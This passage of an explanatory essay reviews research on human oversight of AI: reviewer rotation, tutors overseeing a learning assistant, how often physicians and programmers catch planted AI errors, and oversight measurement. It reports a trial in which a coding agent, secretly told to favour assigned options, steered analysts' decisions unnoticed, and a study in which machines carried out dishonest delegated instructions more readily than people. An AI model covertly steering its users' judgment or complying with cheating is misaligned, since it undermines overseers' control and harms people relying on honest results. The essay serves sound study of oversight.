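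Rotation has some direct experimental support, though it comes from flight simulators. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Those who took the engine task back for ten minutes noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. An engineer could do something similar by fixing every tenth payment bug by hand. Moving reviewers between different systems may relieve boredom, but an engineer who has just arrived from another team won't know that one customer's payments have always worked differently.

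Adding an independent second reviewer works only if both people keep trying. A reviewer who would catch half of the errors alone may relax because someone else is also checking. If each reviewer then catches only 29%, the pair will catch about half between them, no more than one careful reviewer would, even if their misses are unrelated. An employer can reduce this risk by hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second and giving each something different to check. Mitchell and colleagues also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approval, which would rule out the engineer who asked for the change and is waiting to use it.

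Finally, somebody needs the authority to stop the system. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, the manager can ignore a score, but only the technician and the compliance officer can switch the scoring off. In their air traffic control example, controllers can disable a malfunctioning tool themselves. The difference makes sense if a controller has seconds to act and a recruiter has days, provided the technician answers the manager's report before the next shortlist goes out.

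People with the authority to stop a system also need accurate information and a willingness to use that authority. The operators at Three Mile Island could shut off the pumps, and they did so at the wrong moment because their instruments misled them. The plant's managers could have shut down the reactor weeks earlier but didn't, perhaps because a shutdown costs money. A company might therefore give the power to stop an AI agent to someone who won't miss a deadline by using it.

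### Three months of oversight work

Few studies follow people who oversee an AI as part of an ordinary job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a statistics course at a German university for three months. The tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The students produced 2,493 interactions, so the tutors could skip most of them.

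This was action research, in which researchers try to improve a situation while they study it. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires. After the first workshop they redesigned the tutors' software, and the tutors used the new version for about the last three weeks.

The tutors mostly had enough time and freedom to do the work their own way. They disliked it because it was repetitive and they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything, problems that protected time would not have solved. One tutor complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

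Faas and colleagues made six changes:

- A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, for example by length. They valued the control, and it made the work less monotonous.
- A page for sharing conversations gave them a sense of community. Some had already been swapping anonymised examples through private channels.
- An inbox gave tutors feedback on their comments. They liked it but wanted it more often.
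- A button for saving conversations turned out to be useful mainly for discussing hard cases with colleagues.
- A messaging tool let tutors write to a student directly. Some found that this made their work more effective, but the students couldn't reply.
- The researchers also used the tutors' comments to change the assistant's instructions once, telling it to keep its explanations of context short and to give away less in its hints.

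Even after that last change, the tutors were unsure whether their comments mattered. Seven of the eight felt more competent at the task than before, but seven also rated their connection with other people the same or lower, despite what they had said about the sharing page. With so few people, these scores are only suggestive. Faas and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty came from the lack of a regular link between what the tutors wrote and what the assistant did next, rather than from the interface, and that only the people running the course could supply that link.

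The tutors also lacked a standard. One tutor noticed having criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Better software can show reviewers where they disagree and give them a place to discuss it, but somebody still has to decide how much help an assistant should give a student. If nobody does, whichever tutor opens the conversation decides. The manager has the same problem if the employer has never said what a good shortlist is.

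The study covers one course, and it doesn't measure whether the redesign helped tutors find more of the assistant's mistakes. The tutors also had other duties that brought them into contact with students, so people who do nothing but oversight might find the isolation much harder to bear. Reviewing conversations also raises a privacy problem that code review usually doesn't. The reviewer reads what other people wrote to the AI, and any change that brings tutors closer to students also gives students less privacy.

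### Proving that oversight works

Green wants proof that oversight works before deployment, and Gaube and colleagues list evaluating oversight as one of the field's open problems. It is difficult partly because serious errors can be so rare that measuring a change in their rate takes a very large sample. Suppose a team wants to show that a new review procedure halves the rate of serious errors that reach customers, from one in 1,000 outputs to one in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual statistical standard, it would need about 47,000 outputs under each procedure. At 20 outputs a week, that would take 45 years for each procedure.

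Planted errors make a test feasible. To show that the new procedure raises the detection rate from 50% to 75%, the team needs only about 60 planted errors under each procedure. It has to assume that reviewers find real errors about as often as planted ones, which it can check roughly against mistakes discovered later.

Such a test covers only one team, one tool and one kind of error, and it does not measure harms that nobody thought to plant. To test the manager, an employer would add applications with known but wrongly scored qualifications to real batches and see who notices. Some would have to be among the 190 rejections, and a manager who reads only the top ten will find none of those. By Green's standard, an employer with that result could not cite the manager as a safeguard for the people the software rejected.

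## Do reviewers catch the AI's errors?

A manager can't catch mistakes in applications they never open. It is less clear how many mistakes people catch in the work they do open, and all three views depend on this. If reviewers catch most errors, requiring their approval protects people. If they catch errors mainly when something looks wrong, supervision can work only with good alarms. If they catch few under any conditions, the organisation needs safeguards other than human review.

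### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons in all. The paper reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically vary by ten points around the average, a gap of five points is a *g* of 0.5.

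On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. When the person was better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

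People working with an AI did better than the AI alone in only one of two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example. In both tasks the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to leave it to the AI. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, an engineer who knows the payments code is more likely to improve on the AI's work than one who has just joined the team.

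When people chose between fixed options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (*g* = 0.19). The difference between these results was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks could be chance, since only 34 comparisons involved them. Writing code with an AI is a creative task on this definition, while approving a finished pull request or a shortlist is closer to a decision.

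These results come from older systems and probably understate what experienced reviewers can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told the right answers. Only ten papers included any such feedback. Results were somewhat better with feedback (*g* = 0.12, against −0.17 without it), although neither figure is clearly different from zero.

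But AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so it is presumably more common now for the AI to be better than the person at the task and for the person to make the result worse. An average over old experiments can't show how often reviewers catch a modern system's mistakes. Newer studies test this directly by giving people an AI whose errors the researchers already know.

### An AI that gets worse

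Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI gave a verdict on each recording, and the researchers told the physicians that it had scored 96% in validation. But they had edited the verdicts so that the AI's accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, then 50%, and 0% in the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of each heart sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning.

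The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone, while in the other three they did better than the AI but worse than physicians who had not yet seen its verdict. In the last block the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so the physicians caught 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

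Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

This is understandable, because a physician who disagrees with the AI doesn't know which of them is wrong. Suppose a physician working alone is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with the AI on about three recordings in ten when it is 90% accurate, four or five when it is 60% accurate, and eight when it is always wrong. When the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, it makes four times as many errors, but the physician sees only one or two more disagreements in every ten recordings.

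Many physicians seem to have wrongly taken those disagreements as evidence of their own mistakes. Half of the physicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of these answers held steady over the four blocks, but the physicians' confidence in them fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

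Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's errors, but they still miss too many to be relied on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

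These percentages don't carry over to other workplaces. More than a third of the physicians in the heart-sound study were final-year medical students. None of the participants could examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, all of which would make errors easier to catch. But errors were also far more frequent than in most jobs, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. The last block combined false advice with mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated.

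A gradual decline is hard to notice for anyone who sees only their own disagreements with the AI. The hiring manager, much like the physicians, compares a score with their own impression and seldom learns which was right. If a software update made the ranking worse, the manager might notice that they were moving three names down the list instead of one, and attribute it to a weak month for applicants. The engineer has an advantage over both, because they can run the code to check when they disagree with an agent.

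### What engineers do when they review

Many engineers use that advantage sparingly. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs. This is the study behind the shortcuts that Mitchell and colleagues warned about. The developers put much of their effort in before the agent started, by writing standing instructions, agreeing on a plan with it and splitting the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the result, and because there was so much of it, they relied on four shortcuts:

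- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done, and so checked the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists and function names for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer who had only just learned the programming language Go shipped a feature in it after reading every line, and said the lines "looked legit".

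Each shortcut catches some errors and misses others. A plan that says "retry failed payments up to three times" reads the same whether or not the code charges a customer twice. Skimming might reveal a missing file but is unlikely to reveal a missing condition. Checking that the tests pass is the best of the four, but several developers said its value depends on the quality of the tests. Some of them also refused to take shortcuts on important code. One read and approved every line that other systems relied on, because colleagues would ask how it worked.

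Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when people gave agents smaller tasks than they do now. Interviews also can't show how many errors these shortcuts missed.

In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (October 2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a bug that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had warned them that these tests covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden bugs (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

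The researchers traced where each attempt failed. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did some checking beyond the required tests, so laziness explains little. But in 23 cases the extra checks were only generic, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 40 cases the programmer tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the bug. Five programmers looked at that evidence but didn't understand it, and four more saw the bug but failed to fix it.

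One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the example again would never reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it at once, because the balance should be zero. Programmers fixed 75% of the bugs in this task but only 8% in another, so a reviewer's detection rate means little unless we know which errors they are looking for.

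More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden bugs. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The tasks were short and the stakes low, and one participant admitted to checking less for that reason. But a third of the tasks contained a hidden bug and another third an obvious one, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be at work.

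Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on a narrower task, judging AI-written assertions. An assertion is a statement in code about what must be true at that point, for example that a balance is never negative. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If misjudging a correct assertion means rejecting it, then by the earlier formula these reviewers would improve results only if the AI was right less than about 65% of the time.

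The table sets these measurements beside Anthropic's test of permission prompts.

| Study | Reviewers | Error | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's permission test | 1,053 paid testers | A dangerous command | 14% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | A wrong mammogram rating | 20% to 46%, by experience |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | A bug that passes the tests | 39% |
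| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | An incorrect assertion | 49% |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians, last block | A wrong heart-sound verdict | 58% |

These figures don't support a company that counts on its reviewers to catch nearly everything, so the first view needs more than an approval step. They also don't support the strongest version of the third view, that people are incapable of review, because the programmers who thought of the right test usually found the bug.

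### Review in real companies

Laboratory studies measure how well people review when they are asked to, but at work some people have stopped reviewing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer, which the company reached in ten months. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times.

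The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that the company later reversed, one sign of bad code getting through, did not rise. That could mean that the AI reviewers successfully replaced the human ones, that the code was good enough to need less review, or that human review had never caught much. The faults may also not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues say that their measures miss incidents and code that is merely hard to maintain. Nobody knows how many errors there were to find, so we can't calculate a detection rate from the data.

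Public projects show a similar thinning of review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. By June 2026, people wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted pull requests as reviewers had in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests with no detectable AI use. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code by then, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, but across more code. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say.

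AI-written code may get less scrutiny than it needs. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, 2026) found that AI-written pull requests repeated existing code more often than human ones did, yet reviewers responded to them more neutrally or positively. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, agents rarely signalled uncertainty, and users typically discovered errors only when they actively inspected the output. Changes that users had left almost entirely to the agent introduced security weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate of human-written changes. An automatic scanner found those weaknesses, so a team could have found them the same way without reading the code more closely.

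Experienced engineers know that reviewers can miss the AI's errors. In a survey of 21 coding-agent users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. Most of them also didn't want the agent to interrupt them constantly.

### Answering first

The best-known remedy for overreliance on AI is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, usually by having them record their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such procedures can reduce overreliance. Schlicker and colleagues cite that paper as a basis for their study.

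The heart-sound study had half of its physicians answer before seeing the AI's verdict. Over the whole experiment, they did about as well as those who saw the verdict straight away. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, those who answered first got 52% right, while the others got 65%. With 24 people in each group and a gap of about one recording in ten, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but better evidence against relying on it as a safeguard.

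The physicians were as accurate as ever in their first answers in that block, but then replaced some correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. Answering first gives a reviewer two opinions to compare, but no evidence about which is right. Guo and colleagues found something similar in the data on predicting arrests, where answering first improved how often people followed the AI but not their choice of which cases to follow it in. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, object that forcing assumes people know when a question is beyond them. The physicians instead failed to recognize that they were better than the AI.

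An engineer could use a version of the procedure that does produce evidence. Before opening the pull request, they could write down what the code should do in a few awkward cases, such as a payment that succeeds just after the system stops waiting for it. If the code does something else, they can run it to find out why. The successful programmers in the hidden-bug study did something close to this, but nobody in the study had to, so it still needs a proper trial.

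### When explanations help

Explanations made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, and Kaufman and Murali found no overall benefit from adding plain-English explanations to the assertions. Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning fluently. Its wrong diagnoses misled laypeople most, and the effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training.

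That pattern makes sense if an explanation helps only when it makes checking easier. A clinician can compare the explanation with what they see on the skin, whereas a layperson can only judge whether it sounds right. The same applies to hiring software. "Strong fit with the team's culture" gives the manager nothing to check, but "No forklift licence found; see the certificates on page 3" takes ten seconds to confirm or refute. A manager with ten minutes for ten candidates can check only three if each check takes three minutes. If each takes 30 seconds, they can check all ten and have time left for the doubtful ones.

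Unlike a summary such as "refunds handled correctly", a test that shows a $50 charge, a $50 refund and a balance of zero makes code easier to check, because the engineer can see what the agent tried and the result. But even a checkable explanation covers only the cases it includes, so the engineer would still have to notice that none of the tests involves a payment that arrives late.

Berger and colleagues found that in experiments that gave people explanations and also told them the right answers, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30). With explanations alone, they did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31). Only 24 comparisons had both, and no experiment in the set deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Still, people plausibly have to learn which explanations go with wrong answers before explanations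 can help them.

Feedback also preceded the largest improvement in the hidden-bug study. Halfway through, the programmers saw how well their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden bugs before this feedback and 51% after it. In the second half, their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Every participant got the feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain.

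A warning without that kind of detail seems to wear off fast. Programmers fixed half of the hidden bugs that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only one in 11 when a single correct task came in between. Six people were in the second situation, so the difference may not be reliable.

Feedback and general training don't always protect reviewers from an AI's errors. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians have trouble learning from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice was free of errors. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

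### What would settle the question

The laboratory studies use artificial work, and the company data don't show where the errors are. A field trial could address both problems by putting known errors into real review queues and randomly assigning reviewers to different procedures. One group might review as usual, while another has to write down its awkward cases first.

A medium-sized company could run such a trial. Suppose 20 engineers each review 50 AI-written changes a week, and one change in a hundred contains a planted error, which gives ten planted errors a week. With about 60 errors for each procedure, as in the earlier calculation, comparing two procedures would take 12 weeks, or somewhat longer because some reviewers are better than others. The planted errors should be mistakes that the company's own agents have made before. An automatic block would have to keep any planted error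 that a reviewer approves from reaching customers. The trial should also count how many correct changes each group rejects, because otherwise a procedure that merely makes people suspicious would look like a success.

Companies could learn something sooner from their own records by looking back at each serious defect and establishing how much human and automated review it had received, as Chan and colleagues propose, according to Bodkin and colleagues. This takes little effort, but it leaves out defects nobody has found yet. Bodkin and colleagues themselves propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Such an audit would expose the engineer who only scrolled through the pull request, but it would not show whether an engineer who understood the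 code would also have noticed the double charge.

An employer can't experiment with real job applicants' chances, so the wrongly scored applications in the earlier test of the manager would have to be invented. These can show whether the manager catches clear errors, such as a missed licence or a misread diploma, but not whether the manager handles closer calls well, because two experienced managers would disagree about whom to interview and the employer has no right answer to check against.

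## Who makes the choices that have no single right answer?

Two managers may choose different people to interview and both have good reasons. This is a judgment call, a choice with more than one defensible answer and no answer key to show who was right. Judgment calls are the hard case for human control because almost every way of checking a reviewer needs an answer key.

Engineers make judgment calls too. The payments service could retry a failed payment after an hour or after three days, and the tests will pass either way. Quick retries bring in money sooner, while slow ones give a customer with an empty account time for their pay to arrive.

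Anthropic found that people still make most of the planning decisions in coding sessions. But a choice that looks like execution, such as how to measure a result, can determine the result.

To test who makes a judgment call, researchers tell an AI, at random, to favour one of two defensible options and see whether people's choices follow. If people choose the option the AI favoured, the AI influenced the choice more than they did. Researchers plant a preference rather than an error because neither option is wrong.

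### A preference set by coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, reports a randomized trial of this kind. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a programme or treatment, each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service had helped and recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% before extending the service, according to the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026).

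The participants worked with Claude Code for about an hour. They had to make four analytical decisions to reach a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists these decisions along with the recommendation.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment |
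| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Only the enrolled farms |
| How to weight them | Each farm equally | By how much each produces |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

Two invented examples show how much these choices matter. Suppose the service raises yields by 6% and operating costs by 5%. Yield per hectare then easily meets the board's threshold, but yield per dollar spent rises by only about 1%. Or suppose 80 small farms gain 5% each, while 20 large farms, which grow four fifths of the crop, gain 1%. The average farm gains 4.2%, but weighted by production the gain is 1.8%. Neither analyst has made a mistake. The board has to decide whether it cares more about its members' livelihoods or the total harvest, because statistics can't settle that.

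The two comparison methods rest on different assumptions, and the data can't fully test either one. Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms and the others changed over time, and assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the service. Levels adjustment compares the two groups' results directly after allowing for known differences, such as farm size, and assumes that no important difference is missing.

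For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the participants, to make the best honest case for that option, to falsify nothing, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option.

On the four analytical decisions, they sided with the agent 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. About 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when the agent favoured the other one, an effect of 72 percentage points. On a simple reading, the coin determined 72% of the decisions, and in the other 28% people chose for their own reasons, agreeing with the agent half the time by chance.

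When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a position, they changed sides 60% of the time. The agent's disagreement raised the rate of switching by an estimated 53 percentage points. Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网, but a trial of 50 people could have missed a moderate difference between groups.

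The agent's side had a much smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, estimated at 17 points (*p* = 0.069). If the agent had no influence, a result at least that large would turn up about seven times in 100. Each participant made only one recommendation, which left too little data to distinguish 17 points from zero or from twice that size. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that their own estimate didn't support. That effect was 23 points and also inconclusive (*p* = 0.110).

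This is less reassuring than it looks, because the recommendation depends on the estimate and the estimate depends on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An adviser could therefore largely determine a conclusion without mentioning it. The four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, with about three participants for each, so a repeat of the trial might well find a weaker link.

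KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most interesting answer. An effect of 72 points would appear in almost any reasonable analysis, so the late registration hardly matters for that result, but it matters more for the 17-point result.

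### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that somebody had assigned the agent its position. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

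The 15% is weak evidence that they didn't know the agent had influenced them. Someone asked to justify measuring yield per hectare will usually talk about yield per hectare, and would be just as unlikely to mention a textbook or colleague as an agent. But people do misjudge what has influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

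A written justification doesn't show who made the choice. If the engineer's design note argues well for quick retries, a colleague who reviews it learns that quick retries are defensible, but not whether the engineer considered slow ones. KIberblick points out that a review that looks for mistakes won't catch this, because the choice contains no mistake.

The agent had two advantages. In 77% of decisions, it stated its side before the participant had taken one. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, described by Tversky and Kahneman in 1974, in which a first number or proposal pulls later judgments towards it. The agent also argued for only one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Participants could have asked, but in 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

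These conditions favoured the agent. Its instructions required it to take a side, which an ordinary agent might do less firmly. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. They did one task, on synthetic data, for a fictional cooperative. The trial also had no comparison group working with a human assistant. A lead analyst might go along with a confident junior colleague just as often, so the 86% doesn't show that people defer more to software than to each other.

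### Fewer flaws, same influence

The agent also seems to have made the analyses much better. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

Only 11 people worked without an agent, so 55% means six flawed analyses, compared with about three among the 50 people who had one. Chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times. But the coin flips only decided which side an agent took, so unless the researchers also assigned people to the two groups at random, the 11 may have been weaker or less motivated analysts. With so few people, the true flaw rate without an agent could also be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The agent probably prevented errors, but the trial gives only a rough idea of how many.

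If so, taking the agent away to protect people's judgment would do more harm than good. An analyst could decide on their own to measure yield per hectare, then miscode the data and give the board a wrong answer.

No one has to choose between the two, because an agent that can run one version of the analysis can run all 16 combinations of the four analytical choices with little extra effort. If every version clears the board's threshold, it hardly matters who chose. If nine clear it and seven don't, the analyst can show the board which choices the answer depends on and let the board decide. On a smaller scale, Turner recommends that before signing an analysis, an analyst should be able to say why its choices fit the question and how other choices would change the conclusion. The weakness of this approach is that an agent that proposes the alternatives can leave out the one that matters. The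 table above, for instance, doesn't cover whether higher yields exhaust the soil.

Scientists seem to want at least part of this. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, argues that anyone who hands an analysis to an agent needs to understand which methods it used. That understanding is necessary but not sufficient, since the participants in Anthropic's trial knew which methods they had used and could defend them.

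### False consensus

An agent can have preferences even without secret instructions. When the researchers ran an unmodified agent on the same task 123 times, it chose the same five options in 91% of the runs. Two teams that let that agent make all five choices would end up with the same five at least 83% of the time, compared with about 3% if each team flipped a coin for every choice.

This matters because readers treat agreement between teams as evidence that an answer doesn't depend on any one team's habits. Suppose ten teams face the same judgment call between two evenly balanced options. If they decide independently, all ten will agree about one time in 500. If all ten use an agent that favours the same option, and each team follows it 86% of the time, all ten will choose that option more than one time in five. The question will then look settled, even though nobody has learned anything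 new about it. The 86% comes from agents instructed to argue for a side, so the real figure may be lower.

According to 凤凰网, Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such a false consensus and add that it could make reviews of AI safety less independent. Anthropic raises the same worry in a report on a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, suggesting that the analytical choices AI habitually makes could influence what a whole society believes about its economy.

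When many employers use the same hiring software, the same people can be rejected everywhere. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, studied real recommendations from a hiring vendor that many employers share. Of the people who submitted four applications to jobs the vendor screened, 10% got four rejections, and applicants were more likely to be rejected everywhere than if the employers had decided independently. Suppose four employers each reject half of their applicants. If their judgments are unrelated, about 6% of people who apply to all four will be rejected by all of them, but that share could be 50% if the employers use the same ranking for the same kind of job. Each employer's decision might be defensible, but an applicant with an unusual career could still be rejected by every one of them.

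Agreement can be genuine. The unmodified agent may choose difference-in-differences because most specialists would too, in which case little is lost. To find out, researchers would have to compare the agent's choices with those of far more than eleven specialists, each working alone.

### When deference is reasonable

The participants were new to farming, had limited time and heard an honest argument for a defensible option, so it would be unfair to call them careless. The uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model accepts her subordinate's proposal for much the same reasons. An engineer choosing between two equally good software libraries can take the agent's suggestion.

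Deferring to an ordinary agent may even be more sensible than it was in the trial, because a model's usual preference may reflect what it learned from thousands of specialists, while a coin flip contains no information about farming. But the preference may also reflect an accident of training, and the user can't easily tell which.

The case for deference is weaker when the options favour different people. Weighting every farm equally favours small farmers, and weighting by production favours large ones. A cooperative's members would normally expect their board to choose the weighting. If the analyst lets the agent choose and the board sees only the final number, the decision passes to a software company that doesn't know the members, and nobody there has made it. Quick payment retries similarly favour the firm over customers who are short of money.

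Deference also causes trouble when others rely on the judgment being independent. If three managers interview a candidate and all three have read the same AI summary, the employer may get little more than one independent opinion. KIberblick reports that the researchers advise teams to identify which decisions need a person's own judgment and set aside time for those. This seems better than asking people to think hard about everything, which would bring back approval fatigue.

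### Vague goals and dishonest results

In Anthropic's trial, the agent's preference influenced people's decisions. With ethical choices, the problem can instead start with the person, who wants a questionable result and lets the AI work out how to get it.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a simple game. A participant sees a die roll and reports the number, and a higher report earns more money. Some participants reported for themselves, while others delegated the report to a machine in one of several ways:

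- They could write explicit rules that fixed what the machine would report for each number.
- They could choose the examples from which the machine would learn, some honest and some not.
- They could set a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, and leave the rest to the machine.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75% were honest if they gave it explicit rules, but only 12% to 16% were if they gave it a general goal. To cheat with a rule, people have to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a two. They can turn a dial towards profit without saying anything false, although the money comes from the same false reports. The pattern held whether people chose to delegate or had to, so it doesn't just reflect dishonest people preferring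 to delegate.

People could also give instructions in ordinary language. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad." With such instructions, people didn't always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked human agents, but machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

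A company may therefore lose a safeguard it didn't know it had, because some employees refuse when a manager hints that the sales figures should look better. The experiments involved small sums and older language models, and today's models may behave differently. The result for general goals depends less on the model, because it concerns what people are willing to ask for when they don't have to be specific.

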